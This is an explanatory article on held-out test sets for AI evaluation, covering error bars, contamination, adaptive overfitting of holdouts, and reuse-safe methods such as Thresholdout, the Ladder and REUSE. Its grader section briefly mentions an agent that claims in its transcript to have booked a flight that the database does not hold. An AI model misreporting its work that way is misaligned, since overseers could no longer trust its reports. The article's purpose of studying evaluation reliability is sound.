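# Holdout test sets in AI evaluation: unseen cases, recorded gaps and stable grading criteria

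## What a held-out test set is for, and how it can mislead

A held-out test set, or holdout, consists of test cases that the builders of an AI system set aside while building it. They use the share of these cases the system passes to estimate how it will do on cases nobody tuned it for. In July 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced a programme that tests developers' models on datasets the developers cannot access. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*, this is meant to keep test data out of training data, where it would inflate the scores.

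People use scores on held-out test sets to decide whether to release a system, which of two versions to keep, or which product to buy. How far they can trust a score depends on where the test cases came from, how many there are, and what the system's builders did with them beforehand.

### Cases, graders and criteria

A case is one test item. It consists of an input and the criteria, which are the conditions an output must meet to pass. The grader decides whether an output meets the criteria. It may be code, a person, or a language model.

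Anthropic's engineering guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of a support agent handling a refund for a frustrated customer. Code checks that the ticket is closed, that a refund of no more than 100 has gone through, and that the agent verified the customer's identity first. A language model grades the conversation on whether the agent showed empathy and explained the resolution clearly. The guide also distinguishes the transcript of an attempt from its outcome. A booking agent can write that it has booked a flight when the database holds no reservation, and a grader that reads only the transcript would pass it.

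Code-based graders are fast and give the same verdict every time, but they can reject a valid answer in an unexpected form. Model judges can grade free-form answers, but their verdicts vary between runs and need checking against human ones. Human experts are the usual standard of quality, but they are slow and expensive.

### Development set and holdout

Builders use three sets of data. The model learns from the training set. Builders may read, analyse and tune against the development set, which many papers call the validation set. The holdout is for measurement and should not influence any design choice.

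*The Ongiini-Eval-OW Benchmark* (Küpers, 2026) describes a planned 600-item test of translation into two Namibian languages. Teams may use 420 items for error analysis, rewriting prompts and even training. They promise not to look at the other 180 during development, and only the score on those 180 counts as the headline result. Küpers plans to publish all 600 items, so the holdout depends on teams keeping that promise. This is weak protection, but it shows that whether a set is held out depends on how people use it. Even a secret set can stop being a holdout if the team keeps choosing versions by their scores on it.

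We use an invented example throughout. A retailer is building a refund assistant, a language model with instructions and tools for handling refund requests. The team has 140 development cases and 60 holdout cases, with ten holdout cases in each of six categories. Every version the team has tried passes the same 24 holdout cases and fails the same 6, and results on the other 30 vary. Version A passes 39 of the 60 (65%) and version B passes 45 (75%). B passes 9 cases that A fails, A passes 3 that B fails, both pass 36, and both fail 12. The team wants to know whether B is really better and how often it will handle refund requests correctly once customers are using it.

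### What the score estimates

The 60 requests matter to the retailer only as a sample. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in an evaluation as a random draw from a large, unseen "super-population" of questions, and the score as an estimate of the system's average over that population. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026) distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance across the wider universe of similar questions. A single percentage may stand for either. Estimates of generalized accuracy have wider error bars because they must account for chance in which questions were included. Two models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

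That population is the one the cases came from, which may not be the one the retailer serves. Each of the six categories has ten cases, so each counts for a sixth of the score. If half of all real requests fall into a single category, 75% is not the rate customers will experience, and the team would have to reweight the category results to estimate it.

The luck of the draw has a simple size. Suppose a system passes a randomly drawn case with probability p. One result, coded 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, has variance p(1 − p). The average of n independent results has variance p(1 − p)/n. The standard error, roughly the typical distance between the measured pass rate and the true one, is the square root of that:

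SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

The true p is unknown, so the formula uses the measured rate. The standard error for version A is √(0.65 × 0.35/60) = 0.062, or 6.2 percentage points. For version B it is 5.6 points. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, which gives 53% to 77% for A and 64% to 86% for B. Because the standard error shrinks with the square root of n, halving it would take 240 cases.

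Researchers disagree about whether the formula is safe for so small a set. Miller recommends intervals that rely on the central limit theorem, which says that averages of many independent draws follow a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, object that evaluations with fewer than a few hundred cases do not have enough draws. They simulated test results from systems whose true pass rates they knew and counted how often the intervals contained the true rate. With 100 cases, the nominal 95% intervals did so 92.5% of the time. They recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, a formula for proportions that works better in small samples.

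The choice between the simple formula and the Wilson interval makes little difference for the refund assistant's overall score, where the Wilson interval for version A runs from 52% to 76%, but it matters a good deal within a category. If B passes all ten cases in a category, the simple formula gives a standard error of zero, as if the team had shown that B never fails such cases. The Wilson interval runs from 72% to 100%.

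Both approaches assume independent cases. If a team writes five cases from one customer's complaint, a system that misreads the complaint will probably fail all five, so the five cases carry less information than cases from five separate complaints would. Miller measured this effect on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage. The standard error was 1.34 points when he accounted for the grouping and 0.44 when he ignored it.

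To compare A with B, the team should look at the difference on each case rather than compare the two intervals. Both versions faced the same cases, so much of the luck in their scores is shared and cancels out. In Miller's paired method, the difference is +1 for the 9 cases that only B passes, −1 for the 3 that only A passes, and 0 for the other 48. The average difference is 10 points, with a standard error of 5.7. Treating the scores as coming from separate sets of cases would have given a standard error of 8.3. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) also recommends paired comparison as a general practice, since it requires nothing extra. Even so, the 95% interval for B's lead runs from about −1 to +21 points, so the holdout favours B but doesn't settle the matter, even before considering how the team arrived at B.

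That question matters because the arithmetic is valid only if the team chose the system without reference to these cases. If somebody built B by studying the holdout failures and repairing them, its results on the 60 cases no longer represent its results on other requests, and its measured pass rate will tend to be too high. The standard error would still be 5.6 points, because it measures only random scatter, not bias.

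### Three kinds of exposure

Exposure is any influence of a test case on the system under test, and it can come about in three ways.

The most familiar problem, usually called contamination, is that holdout cases get into the training data. For example, the retailer might fine-tune its assistant (train it further on a smaller set of examples) on old support conversations that happen to include some holdout cases.

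Holdout cases can also shape a system through design choices. Suppose a developer reads a failed holdout case about a purchase made partly with a gift card, then writes thirty new training conversations about gift cards. The case has shaped the system even though none of its text entered the training data.

Using a holdout to choose between sets of instructions can expose it even if nobody reads the cases. If the team runs a dozen sets on the holdout and keeps the one with the highest score, the choice favours both instructions that are better in general and instructions that happen to fit these 60 cases.

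Kumaresan, Madhusudhanan and Kezendirane (2026), in *அகரம் / Agaram 2.5B*, offer a labelling scheme that keeps these routes apart. They built a Tamil-language chat model and wrote most of their own conversational tests for it. In their scheme a set has data-design exposure if they used failures on it to write training scenarios. It has selection exposure if they used it to choose a checkpoint (a saved version of the model), a training setting or a data mixture. Only a set that influenced neither counts as held out. Their main sets fall out as follows:

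| Test set | Prompts | Data-design exposure | Selection exposure | Held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First open-chat set | 100 | yes | yes | no |
| Identity probe | 15 | yes | yes | no |
| Crisis probe | 10 | yes | yes | no |
| Second open-chat set | 148 | no | yes | no |
| Chat-development set | 100 | no | yes | no |
| Everyday-chat set | 50 | no | no | yes |
| Sealed set | 100 | no | no | yes |

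They report each test item's overlap with the training text separately, as the share of the item's 13-token sequences that also occur in the pretraining data (a token is a word or piece of a word). A full account of a test set under this scheme needs both the label and the overlap figure.

The Agaram project also shows why "not in the training data" is a weaker claim than "held out". Kumaresan and colleagues searched their fine-tuning records for copies of the evaluation prompts and found none, so the tests were clean by the ordinary standard. But the team had written some of those records in response to failures on the tests, and several scenarios matched particular items, including all five safety items in the first open-chat set. A search for matching text cannot detect when test results have influenced what developers write for training.

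That influence shows in the probe scores. After the first of three rounds of targeted fine-tuning, the model gave a crisis helpline number in none of its 10 replies on the crisis probe, and after the third it did so in 7. Fully correct replies on the identity probe rose from 6 to 8 of 15. The team had kept the everyday-chat set out of this process. On its 50 prompts, the model averaged 21.0 usable replies before the rounds and 22.3 after them, while a control model trained only on repeated older data averaged 22.0. The team concluded that it could detect no change. It noted that 50 prompts would miss a modest improvement, and the probes also covered narrower skills than the chat set did. Still, a reader who saw only the probe scores would have thought the model had improved much more.

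When grading is noisy, the top score in a comparison tends to be inflated by chance. The team released one checkpoint to the public partly because it led in a comparison on the first open-chat set, where a model judge had rated 57 of its 100 replies usable. When the same judge graded the identical replies three more times, it passed 46, 49 and 52, so the 57 was a high result from a noisy grader.

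Some test sets are only partly unseen. In one test of instruction following, none of the prompts appeared in Agaram's pretraining data, but Tamil translations of the stock phrases used to build some of them did. The base model scored 19.6% on the prompts built from those phrases and 10.0% on prompts written from native Tamil text. Kumaresan and colleagues consider the gap consistent with exposure to the phrases but do not claim to have isolated the cause.

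### Four failures and a standing tension

The refund team's holdout can mislead it in four ways. First, the cases can leak to the builders or the model, which is why some evaluators keep them in sealed storage. Second, the team can consult the set too often, so that each round of choices fits later versions a little more closely to these 60 cases (adaptive overfitting). Third, the cases may not separate good systems from bad ones. In this set, 24 of the 60 always pass and 6 always fail, so half are non-discriminating and don't help compare A with B. Fourth, the grading may change once results are in, sometimes because graders revise their idea of a good answer as they read outputs (criteria drift), and sometimes because somebody relaxes a pass mark.

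The obvious protection against most of this is to fix everything in advance. In *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, El Filali and Bedar (2026) describe an evaluation as an instrument made up of its inputs, its method of running the model and its grading logic. On that view, a team that changes any of these between two measurements can't tell whether a change in the results came from the system or the instrument. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of ten governments' AI bodies, is equally firm in its best-practice guide to automated testing, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), that evaluators should judge all outputs with the same criteria, rubrics and graders.

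But test sets contain mistakes. Anthropic reports that its model Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking case as written because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the user a better result than the expected answer. An audit of Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, found tasks whose graders looked for a file in a location that was not given in the instructions. Omissions are as common as errors, since the people who write cases cannot foresee every request. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science therefore accepts, in the same guide, that evaluators may need to refine a scoring rubric after seeing early outputs, provided they document what they changed, why, and how it affected the results.

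Scores are comparable only if the test set stays the same, but errors in the set have to be corrected for the scores to be accurate. Suppose the refund team finds that one holdout case wrongly fails any offer of store credit, and that version B made such an offer. Correcting the case raises B from 45 passes to 46. The new figure is a better estimate of how B performs, but the team can't compare it with A's 39 until it regrades A under the corrected rule.

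## How repeated use of a holdout biases its scores

When a team picks the version with the highest holdout score, that score tends to be too high. Suppose 100 systems answer 60 yes-or-no cases by flipping a coin. Each has a true pass rate of 50%, and each score has a standard error of 6.5 percentage points. The highest of 100 independent draws from a bell curve is, on average, about 2.5 standard errors above the mean, so the best of these systems will score about 66%. On new cases, it will pass about half, like the others.

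The bias grows slowly with the number of systems and shrinks as the test set gets larger. The best of 10 coin-flippers will average about 60% on the 60 cases, and the best of 1,000 about 71%. With 600 cases instead of 60, the best of 100 will average only 55%. Real versions of one system pass and fail many of the same cases, so the bias in their scores is smaller than these figures suggest, but in the same direction.

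### Three sources of error

*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) studies AI agents that improve themselves in a loop. In each round, a proposer, usually a language model, suggests changes to the current system, and the loop tests them on a fixed set of cases. A change that does well enough becomes part of the system, which the paper calls a promotion. A promotion is false if the new system is actually no better than the one it replaces. A human team does much the same thing when it keeps adjusting its instructions and rerunning the holdout.

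They attribute false promotions to three sources. The first is within-round selection: if a team tests eight candidates and takes the highest score, it favours candidates that got lucky. The second is repeated testing, because small risks add up over many rounds. A test that wrongly accepts a useless change 5% of the time has a 64% chance of accepting at least one in 20 independent rounds. The third is adaptive dependence, which arises when the proposer uses earlier holdout results to decide what to try next, then tests the new candidate on the same cases.

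Within-round selection and repeated testing would cause errors even if the team had fresh cases for every round. The standard statistical remedy for both is to count the tests and require stronger evidence in each one. The simplest version, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. A team that plans 20 tests and accepts a 5% risk of any false promotion would run each test at a 0.25% significance level.

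### Why counting the tests is not enough

The Bonferroni correction works if the team chose each candidate without using the cases that will test it. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack that shows what can happen when the team does use them.

Suppose a test has 60 refund requests, each with a hidden correct answer of "approve" or "refuse". An attacker who knows nothing about refunds submits 100 random answer sheets and learns only the total score of each. They keep the sheets with at least half the answers right, which will be about 55. They then make a final sheet that answers each request the way most of the kept sheets did.

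Because the attacker has thrown out the unlucky sheets, each remaining sheet is right on about 54.7% of the requests instead of 50%. A majority vote among 55 such sheets magnifies this small advantage, so the last sheet will get about 45 of the 60 right on average, or 76%. If the team counts 101 tests and applies the Bonferroni correction with a total error of 5%, a sheet needs 44 correct answers to count as better than guessing. The last sheet will get at least that many more than half the time, although the correction was supposed to hold the risk to 5%. The attacker's method is still no better than guessing on any request outside the 60.

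The correction fails because the attacker built the last sheet out of the scores. A different set of 60 requests would have produced different scores and a different last sheet. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues describe this in *Guilt Free Data Reuse* as a hidden and possibly very large multiple-testing problem. The correction has to count all the tests the analyst would have run if the data had come out differently, and that number can grow exponentially with the number of rounds. Here the attacker could have kept any of 2^100 combinations of sheets, but the correction allowed for only 101 tests.

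Adaptive choice also changes how many cases a team needs. Suppose a team fixes 100 candidates in advance and wants all 100 scores to be within 5 points of the truth, with 95% confidence. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average can stray, guarantees this with about 1,660 cases. With 60 cases, it guarantees only that the scores are within 26 points. The requirement grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates, so a thousand candidates would not need many more cases than a hundred. If the team instead chooses each candidate based on the exact scores of earlier ones, the requirement can, in the worst case, grow in proportion to the number of candidates. The team would then do just as well to collect a fresh holdout for each candidate.

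A developer who tries many small changes, keeps those that raise the holdout score and combines them is following the same steps as someone attacking the holdout. Few developers intend this, and part of the gain in score reflects real skill. Three published remedies let developers keep working this way but restrict what they learn from the holdout.

### Thresholdout: answer from the holdout only when necessary

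In 2015 Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, proposed placing a program called Thresholdout between the analyst and the holdout. The analyst has full access to a training set but can reach the holdout only through this program. For each candidate the program does the following:

1. It computes the candidate's average score on the training set and on the holdout.
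2. It compares the gap between the two averages with a threshold T, such as 0.01, after adding random noise to the threshold.
3. If the gap is below the noisy threshold, it returns the training average, which tells the analyst only that the two roughly agree.
4. If the gap is above it, the program returns the holdout average with noise added. It also deducts one from a fixed budget and draws new noise for the threshold.
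5. Once the budget is used up, it gives no more answers.

The training set in this scheme can be any additional dataset, so the refund team could use its 140 development cases. Suppose T is 4 points and there is no noise. If a version passes 80% of the development cases and 78% of the holdout cases, the scheme would return 80%. If it passes 80% and 65%, the scheme would return 65%, and the team would have one fewer holdout-based answer left.

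The noise follows a technique from privacy research called differential privacy. A randomised procedure is differentially private if replacing any one record in the data barely changes the probability of any output. In the pure form of the definition, the probability can change by at most a factor of e^ε, where the small number ε sets the strength of the protection. Privacy researchers use this property to stop people from learning about an individual patient in a medical dataset. It helps here because an analyst who can learn little about any single test case can't fit a system to the quirks of the test set. Dwork and colleagues prove that whatever an analyst builds from differentially private answers will, with high probability, score about the same on the holdout as on new data.

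Their theorem for Thresholdout sets out the price. Suppose the analyst asks about m candidates and wants every answer to be within τ of the truth, except with probability β. If the budget is B, the guarantee lasts until the budget runs out, provided that the number of holdout cases is at least a constant times

[ln(m/β)/τ²] × min{B, √(B · ln(ln(m/β)/τ))}

The required holdout size depends on the number of candidates only through a logarithm, so a large holdout can serve for an enormous number of them. Each time a candidate does noticeably better on the training set than it should, it uses up some of the holdout, because the program then has to give out real information. The term in the first bracket is, up to a constant, the number of cases the analyst would need for m candidates fixed in advance. Thresholdout therefore does not reduce the 1,660 cases required in the earlier calculation,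 and a 60-case holdout is far too small for its guarantee.

Dwork and colleagues demonstrated the method on artificial data. They generated 20,000 records with 10,000 random attributes each, labeled each record +1 or −1 by coin flip, and split the records equally into a training set and a holdout. Because the labels were unrelated to the attributes, no classifier could be right more than half the time. Their simulated analyst picked the attributes most strongly correlated with the label in the training set. It kept those whose correlation had the same sign in the holdout and was large enough in both sets, then combined them into a simple classifier.

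With 500 attributes selected, the classifier scored over 63% on both the training set and the holdout. An analyst who looked only at these two scores would have seen no sign of overfitting, because they agreed. Fresh data showed that the true accuracy was 50%. As with the answer sheets, each attribute matched the holdout labels slightly better by chance, and the classifier combined hundreds of these chance matches.

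When the analyst made the same checks through Thresholdout, the method prevented overfitting to the holdout and gave a valid estimate of the classifier's accuracy. In a second experiment by Dwork and colleagues, 20 of the attributes carried a weak real signal. The analyst still found a good classifier through Thresholdout, so the protection had not hidden the signal.

The demonstration used looser settings than the theorem requires, and a different kind of noise. With T set at 0.04, the reported accuracy could also be off by up to 4 points when the two averages were within 4 points of each other. An error that large is acceptable when the risk is mistaking 50% for 63%, but less acceptable for a team whose versions differ by 3 points.

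### The Ladder: publish a score only when it is a clear improvement

On Kaggle, which hosts machine-learning contests, teams repeatedly submit predictions and see their scores on a public leaderboard. Kaggle computes the final ranking on a separate, private part of the test set. This keeps the ranking reliable, but it doesn't keep the public scores accurate during the contest. Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder algorithm to do that.

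The organiser fixes a step size, say 5 points. The Ladder compares each submission's holdout score with the best score published so far. If the new score is higher by more than the step, the Ladder publishes it, rounded to the nearest multiple of the step. Otherwise it shows the old best score again. If the best score is 75%, a submission that scores 77% and one that scores 60% both get 75% as the reply.

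The Ladder's rule hides what the answer-sheet attacker needs to know, which is which random sheets did slightly better than average. Releasing a score only after a sufficient improvement also limits how much anybody can learn. Scores run from 0 to 100%, so with a 5-point step there can be only about 20 improvements, however many submissions arrive. The times of those improvements and the published scores are all that a competitor learns.

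If the record of the whole exchange fits into k bits, the exchange could have gone at most 2^k ways. Each of these possible histories determines the competitor's next submission, so an ordinary statistical bound applies to that submission. A correction for all 2^k possibilities then covers the one that actually happens. Dwork and colleagues use the same argument for SparseValidate, a method that returns only yes or no and limits how often the rarer answer may occur.

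Blum and Hardt measure the Ladder by its leaderboard error, which is the largest gap at any time between the published best score and the true score of the best submission so far. For k submissions and n cases, the error is with high probability at most of the order of

(log(kn)/n)^(1/3)

If the organiser publishes precise scores, the answer-sheet attack produces an error of order √(k/n), which grows much faster with the number of submissions than the Ladder's bound does. No method can do better than order √(log(k)/n), even when competitors fix all their submissions beforehand. The Ladder's guarantee is weak for small test sets because of its cube root. Ignoring the logarithm, halving the error bound takes eight times as many cases, compared with four times for an ordinary standard error. For 20 submissions and 60 cases the formula gives 0.49, so even if the unstated constant were 1, the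 guarantee would allow an error of 49 percentage points.

The Ladder also gives an accurate score only for the best submission and little information about the others, even though developers may want accurate scores for those too. Blum and Hardt chose this weaker goal deliberately, because earlier work had shown that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient method can accurately answer more than about n² adaptively chosen questions.

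Since the right step size is hard to guess before a contest, Blum and Hardt also give a version of the Ladder that sets it automatically. This version publishes a new score only if the score beats the old best by more than one standard error of the case-by-case differences between the two submissions. For the refund assistant, that standard error is 5.7 points and B leads A by 10, so the Ladder would publish B's score. The test is lenient, with a significance level of roughly 0.15. They call its use here a heuristic because adaptive choice undermines its assumptions.

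Blum and Hardt tested this version of the Ladder in a simulated contest with 4,000 public labels. The answer-sheet attack quickly inflated the scores under Kaggle's system. Under the Ladder, the bias stayed within what chance would produce among random submissions, even though they had adapted the attack to work better against it. They also reran a real Kaggle contest on predicting photo quality, using 1,785 submissions from 200 teams, and got nearly the same rankings as Kaggle. That contest had shown little overfitting, so the rerun is evidence that the Ladder does little harm to an honest contest. The evidence that it prevents overfitting comes from the simulation.

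Hardt (2017), in *Climbing a shaky ladder*, improved the guarantee by adding noise to both the comparison and the published score. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the error for n test cases falls from the order of n^(−1/3) to n^(−0.4), so halving it takes between five and six times as many cases instead of eight. Hardt also proves that a method cannot beat n^(−1/3) if its published scores stay close to the measured ones, so beating that rate requires giving up some accuracy in each published score. Improving on n^(−0.4) would also improve the best known methods for the general problem of answering adaptive questions, where researchers had been stuck for years.

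### REUSE: return only the decision

The Ladder still publishes some scores, but under REUSE, the method that Sun and colleagues propose for self-improving systems, the proposer learns only whether the method promoted a candidate, and which one. Bertran, Roth and Wu have also tried one-bit feedback, with AI research agents. In return for limiting feedback, REUSE guarantees that, with a probability of at least 95%, say, every promotion in the run is a real improvement. This is a stronger guarantee than a bound on the error of the best score.

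The guarantee assumes that the evaluation cases are a random sample from the population of interest, drawn independently of the development data, the starting system and any randomness in the proposer. It also assumes that the evaluation cases influence later candidates only through the promotion decisions. A developer who reads even one failed holdout case breaks this second assumption, as does a dashboard that displays the holdout score. The proposer may otherwise use the development data in any way.

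Under these assumptions, REUSE can treat adaptive dependence as a counting problem. Before anybody runs the holdout, one could list every possible sequence of decisions and the candidate that the proposer would offer after each. These sequences form a large tree that does not depend on the holdout, so each comparison in it is an ordinary test of two fixed systems. Because the actual run follows one path through the tree, a correction that covers the whole tree also covers the run.

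Each comparison uses a paired sign test, which counts the candidate's wins among the M cases on which it and the current system get different results. If the candidate is no better than the current system, it wins each of these cases with probability at most one half. The p-value is the probability of getting at least that many heads in M tosses of a fair coin.

REUSE then divides the total permitted error, α, among all the comparisons in the tree. In round t, after p earlier promotions and with K candidates per round, each comparison receives

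δ(t, p) = α · w(t) · v(p) / [C(t − 1, p) · K^(p+1)]

where w(t) = 1/[t(t + 1)] and v(p) = 1/[(p + 1)(p + 2)].

C(t − 1, p) is the number of ways to place p promotions among the t − 1 earlier rounds. Each promotion could have gone to any of K candidates, so there are C(t − 1, p) · K^p possible histories, and dividing by that number corrects for adaptive dependence. Dividing by another factor of K corrects for the choice among the current candidates. The weights w(t), which are 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on, correct for repeated testing and add up to 1 over an unlimited number of rounds. The weights v(p) do the same for the number of promotions. When the error is added up over every candidate, history and round, the denominator cancels and the total is at most α.

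Sun and colleagues allocate half of each δ to the sign test and half to a lower bound on the size of the improvement. REUSE adds up these bounds over the promotions to give a certified minimum for total progress, and does not reveal this figure to the proposer.

### What REUSE would say about versions A and B

The refund team could apply this to its two versions if it were starting with an untouched holdout. A and B get different results on 12 cases, and B wins 9 of them. The probability of 9 or more heads in 12 fair tosses is 299/4,096, or 0.073. B's lead would therefore not be significant at the 5% level in a single one-sided test, even without a correction for reuse.

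With one candidate per round and a total error of 0.05, REUSE allots the first comparison an error of 0.05 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 0.0125. Half of that goes to the sign test, so its p-value must be at most 0.00625. B would need to win at least 11 of the 12, because 10 wins give a p-value of 0.019 and 11 give 0.0032.

The test then quickly becomes stricter. In round 20, after three promotions, C(19, 3) is 969, and the test's share of the error is about 0.000000003. To meet that threshold, a candidate needs at least 29 wins out of 29, or 33 out of 34 if it loses once.

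| Round | Earlier promotions | Highest p-value allowed | Fewest wins needed if there are no losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.00625 | 8 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.00069 | 11 |
| 20 | 0 | 0.00003 | 16 |
| 20 | 3 | 0.000000003 | 29 |

These demands are close to impossible to meet with a holdout of 60 cases. The smallest lead that could win promotion over A in the first round is eight wins and no losses, which would give a version that passes 47 cases and fails 13, including six that no version has ever passed. A challenger in the second round would need at least 11 wins. Even if it fixed the other seven failures and broke nothing, it would still have to pass four of those six. The team could expect one certified promotion from this holdout, and probably no more.

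Sun and colleagues give an approximate formula for the smallest improvement that their method can reliably detect:

√(2dL/n), where L = ln(2/δ)

Here d is the share of cases on which the two systems differ, which is 0.2 for A and B. With 60 cases, the team can reliably detect only a lead of about 18 points or more in the first round. To detect a true lead of 10 points, the team would need about 200 cases in round one and nearly 800 in round 20, after three promotions.

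It therefore makes sense for a team with a small holdout to choose among candidates on the development set and test only the finished one on the holdout. In REUSE, K is 1 if the team uses development data to pick one candidate per round, and rounds in which nobody consults the holdout add no bias.

Part of this strictness is unavoidable. Sun and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of acceptance rules, if the bar rises much more slowly with the number of promotions than theirs does, a proposer who sees only the promotion decisions can force a false promotion. As in the answer-sheet attack, but with yes-or-no replies, the proposer learns which worthless changes do well on these particular cases. It attaches each one to a small genuine improvement, adjusted so that the pair wins promotion only if the worthless change does well. After enough promotions, it combines the lucky worthless changes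 into one candidate, which scores much better on the holdout but is no better in reality. The proof uses graded scores, however, so it leaves open whether the result holds for every rule on pass/fail cases.

### The Covertype experiment

Sun and colleagues tested REUSE on Covertype, a dataset of forest plots, where the task was to predict whether a plot had one particular type of tree cover. In each round, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small language model, proposed up to eight changes to a conventional machine-learning classifier, each altering at most two settings. Each run lasted 200 rounds and reused an evaluation set of either 2,000 or 10,000 cases. The researchers repeated the experiment with 30 random seeds for each size and judged every promotion on a separate set of 50,000 cases that none of the methods could access. A promotion counted as false if it brought no improvement on that set.

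The paper compares REUSE with seven other methods. Five of them promote whichever candidate has the largest positive gain on the evaluation set, and differ in which earlier version the proposer edits. The PACE-style method requires each candidate to pass a paired test at the 5% level. The Bonferroni-style method divides that 5% by 1,600, the number of potential comparisons in a run.

| Method | Promotions per run (2,000 / 10,000 cases) | False promotions in 30 runs | Final improvement, in points |
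|---|---|---|---|
| Empirical best-of-K | 13.0 / 14.2 | 75 / 71 | 7.04 / 7.19 |
| SICA-style | 12.3 / 12.5 | 72 / 62 | 6.36 / 6.56 |
| DGM-style | 6.4 / 7.2 | 34 / 18 | 3.89 / 4.03 |
| Elite | 14.3 / 13.7 | 89 / 59 | 6.72 / 6.85 |
| Niche-elite | 12.3 / 12.4 | 71 / 44 | 6.46 / 6.37 |
| PACE-style | 6.4 / 8.1 | 4 / 3 | 6.45 / 7.23 |
| Bonferroni-style | 1.3 / 6.5 | 0 / 0 | 2.35 / 6.90 |
| REUSE | 3.2 / 5.9 | 0 / 0 | 7.02 / 7.19 |

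Taking the highest score led to many false promotions. With 2,000 cases, about one in five of Elite's promotions were false. A larger evaluation set helped less than one might expect, as best-of-K still made 71 false promotions with 10,000 cases. REUSE made none at either size and finished about as far ahead as the best other method.

The comparison is weaker evidence for the theory than it looks, because these runs do not show that the extra allowance for adaptive dependence was needed. The Bonferroni-style method makes no such allowance, and it also made no false promotions. Most of the reduction in false promotions came from requiring a significance test of any kind, since best-of-K made 75 and the uncorrected PACE-style rule made only four.

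Unlike the others, REUSE also screened candidates on the 20,000 development cases before sending promising ones to the evaluation set. In a follow-up with ten new seeds and a 2,000-case evaluation set, standard REUSE consulted that set only about four times per run. Sun and colleagues also ran a variant that consulted the set in every round. It again made no false promotions, but with 2,000 cases it averaged one promotion per run, compared with 3.2 for standard REUSE. The screen seems to account for much of REUSE's progress with the smaller set.

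Sun and colleagues also isolated the effect of the significance test. They weakened the screen by cutting the development set to 500 cases, so that poor candidates would get through. Over ten runs with 10,000 evaluation cases, REUSE rejected all nine candidates that brought no real improvement and promoted 47 that did. When they removed the significance test and promoted every candidate that passed the screen, they made six false promotions across five of the ten runs.

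The false promotions did little harm in this experiment. With 2,000 cases, best-of-K finished 0.02 points ahead of REUSE, well within the noise, and its evaluation score overstated its final improvement by only 0.43 points. In the follow-up runs, the minimum improvement REUSE could certify averaged 0.74 points, far below the 6.38 measured on the separate test set.

All these results come from one classification task, with a small model choosing settings from a fixed list. A stronger model that can rewrite code might find more real improvements, or more ways to fit the evaluation cases. Sun and colleagues leave coding agents and further training of language models to future work.

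## How much bias repeated use has caused in practice

The theory of holdout reuse describes the worst case. To measure the effect in practice, researchers score the same systems both on cases that developers have used many times and on cases that nobody has used. The difference has mostly been small when the test set had thousands of cases and developers saw only scores. It has been much larger in some experiments where developers could read the cases or the system could recognise them.

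### Researchers and contestants on large test sets

For about a decade, researchers compared and tuned image classifiers on the same test pictures from two public labelled collections, ImageNet and CIFAR-10. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) checked whether this had inflated the scores. They built a new test set for each collection by repeating the original procedure as closely as they could. For ImageNet, they took Flickr photos uploaded in a similar period to the originals and paid crowd workers to confirm what each one showed. They then ran existing classifiers on 10,000 new ImageNet pictures and 2,000 new CIFAR-10 pictures.

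Every classifier did worse on the new pictures. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet, where the best classifier went from 82.9% to 72.2%. The rankings hardly changed. AlexNet, a landmark early network, came 64th on both versions of ImageNet.

Recht and colleagues split each drop into three parts. The adaptivity gap is the inflation caused by tuning on the old test set, the distribution gap is the effect of the new pictures being harder or easier, and the rest is chance. With 10,000 pictures, chance accounts for only about one point either way. To separate the other two, they looked at how the drop varied between classifiers. If tuning were to blame, the later classifiers, which came out of more years of tuning, should have lost the most. In fact they lost the least. On ImageNet the scores lay close to a straight line:

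new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 points

A classifier that scored 70% on the old images would score 57.5% on the new ones, a loss of 12.5 points, while one that scored 80% would score 68.6%, a loss of 11.4. Each extra point on the old images therefore corresponded to about 1.11 points on the new ones. On CIFAR-10, it corresponded to 1.69 points.

Recht and colleagues attribute most of the drop in accuracy to which pictures were chosen. They drew three ImageNet test sets from the same pool of candidates, varying only how many crowd workers had to agree that a picture belonged in its category. All three sets were correctly labelled, yet average accuracy was 11.8 points below the original on one, 3.2 below on another and 2.1 above on the third. This seemingly minor change in selection moved average accuracy by 13.9 points, more than the drop itself.

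They could not rule out that reuse had lowered every classifier's score by roughly the same amount without changing the rankings. Testing for this requires unused cases from exactly the same source as the used ones.

Kaggle normally splits a contest's test set into public and private parts at random. In 2019 Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, compared public and private scores in 120 classification contests with at least 1,000 submissions each and found little sign of overfitting. The evidence was less clear for the highest-scoring submissions, but any effect there was typically below one percentage point of accuracy.

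Some contests did show large gaps, and the researchers found a likely cause for most of them. The organisers of a contest on brain recordings had divided the cases by person instead of at random. Other contests had very small test sets, such as one with 400 public cases and 100 private ones, and another with 209 of each.

Roelofs and colleagues judged overfitting by scores rather than changes in ranking, because when many contestants have almost the same score, chance alone can reshuffle them between the public and private leaderboards. They conclude that substantial overfitting is unlikely in ordinary machine-learning work. They also question whether limiting the reuse of test sets makes results more reliable, and suggest that differences between the test population and the real one may be a more pressing problem.

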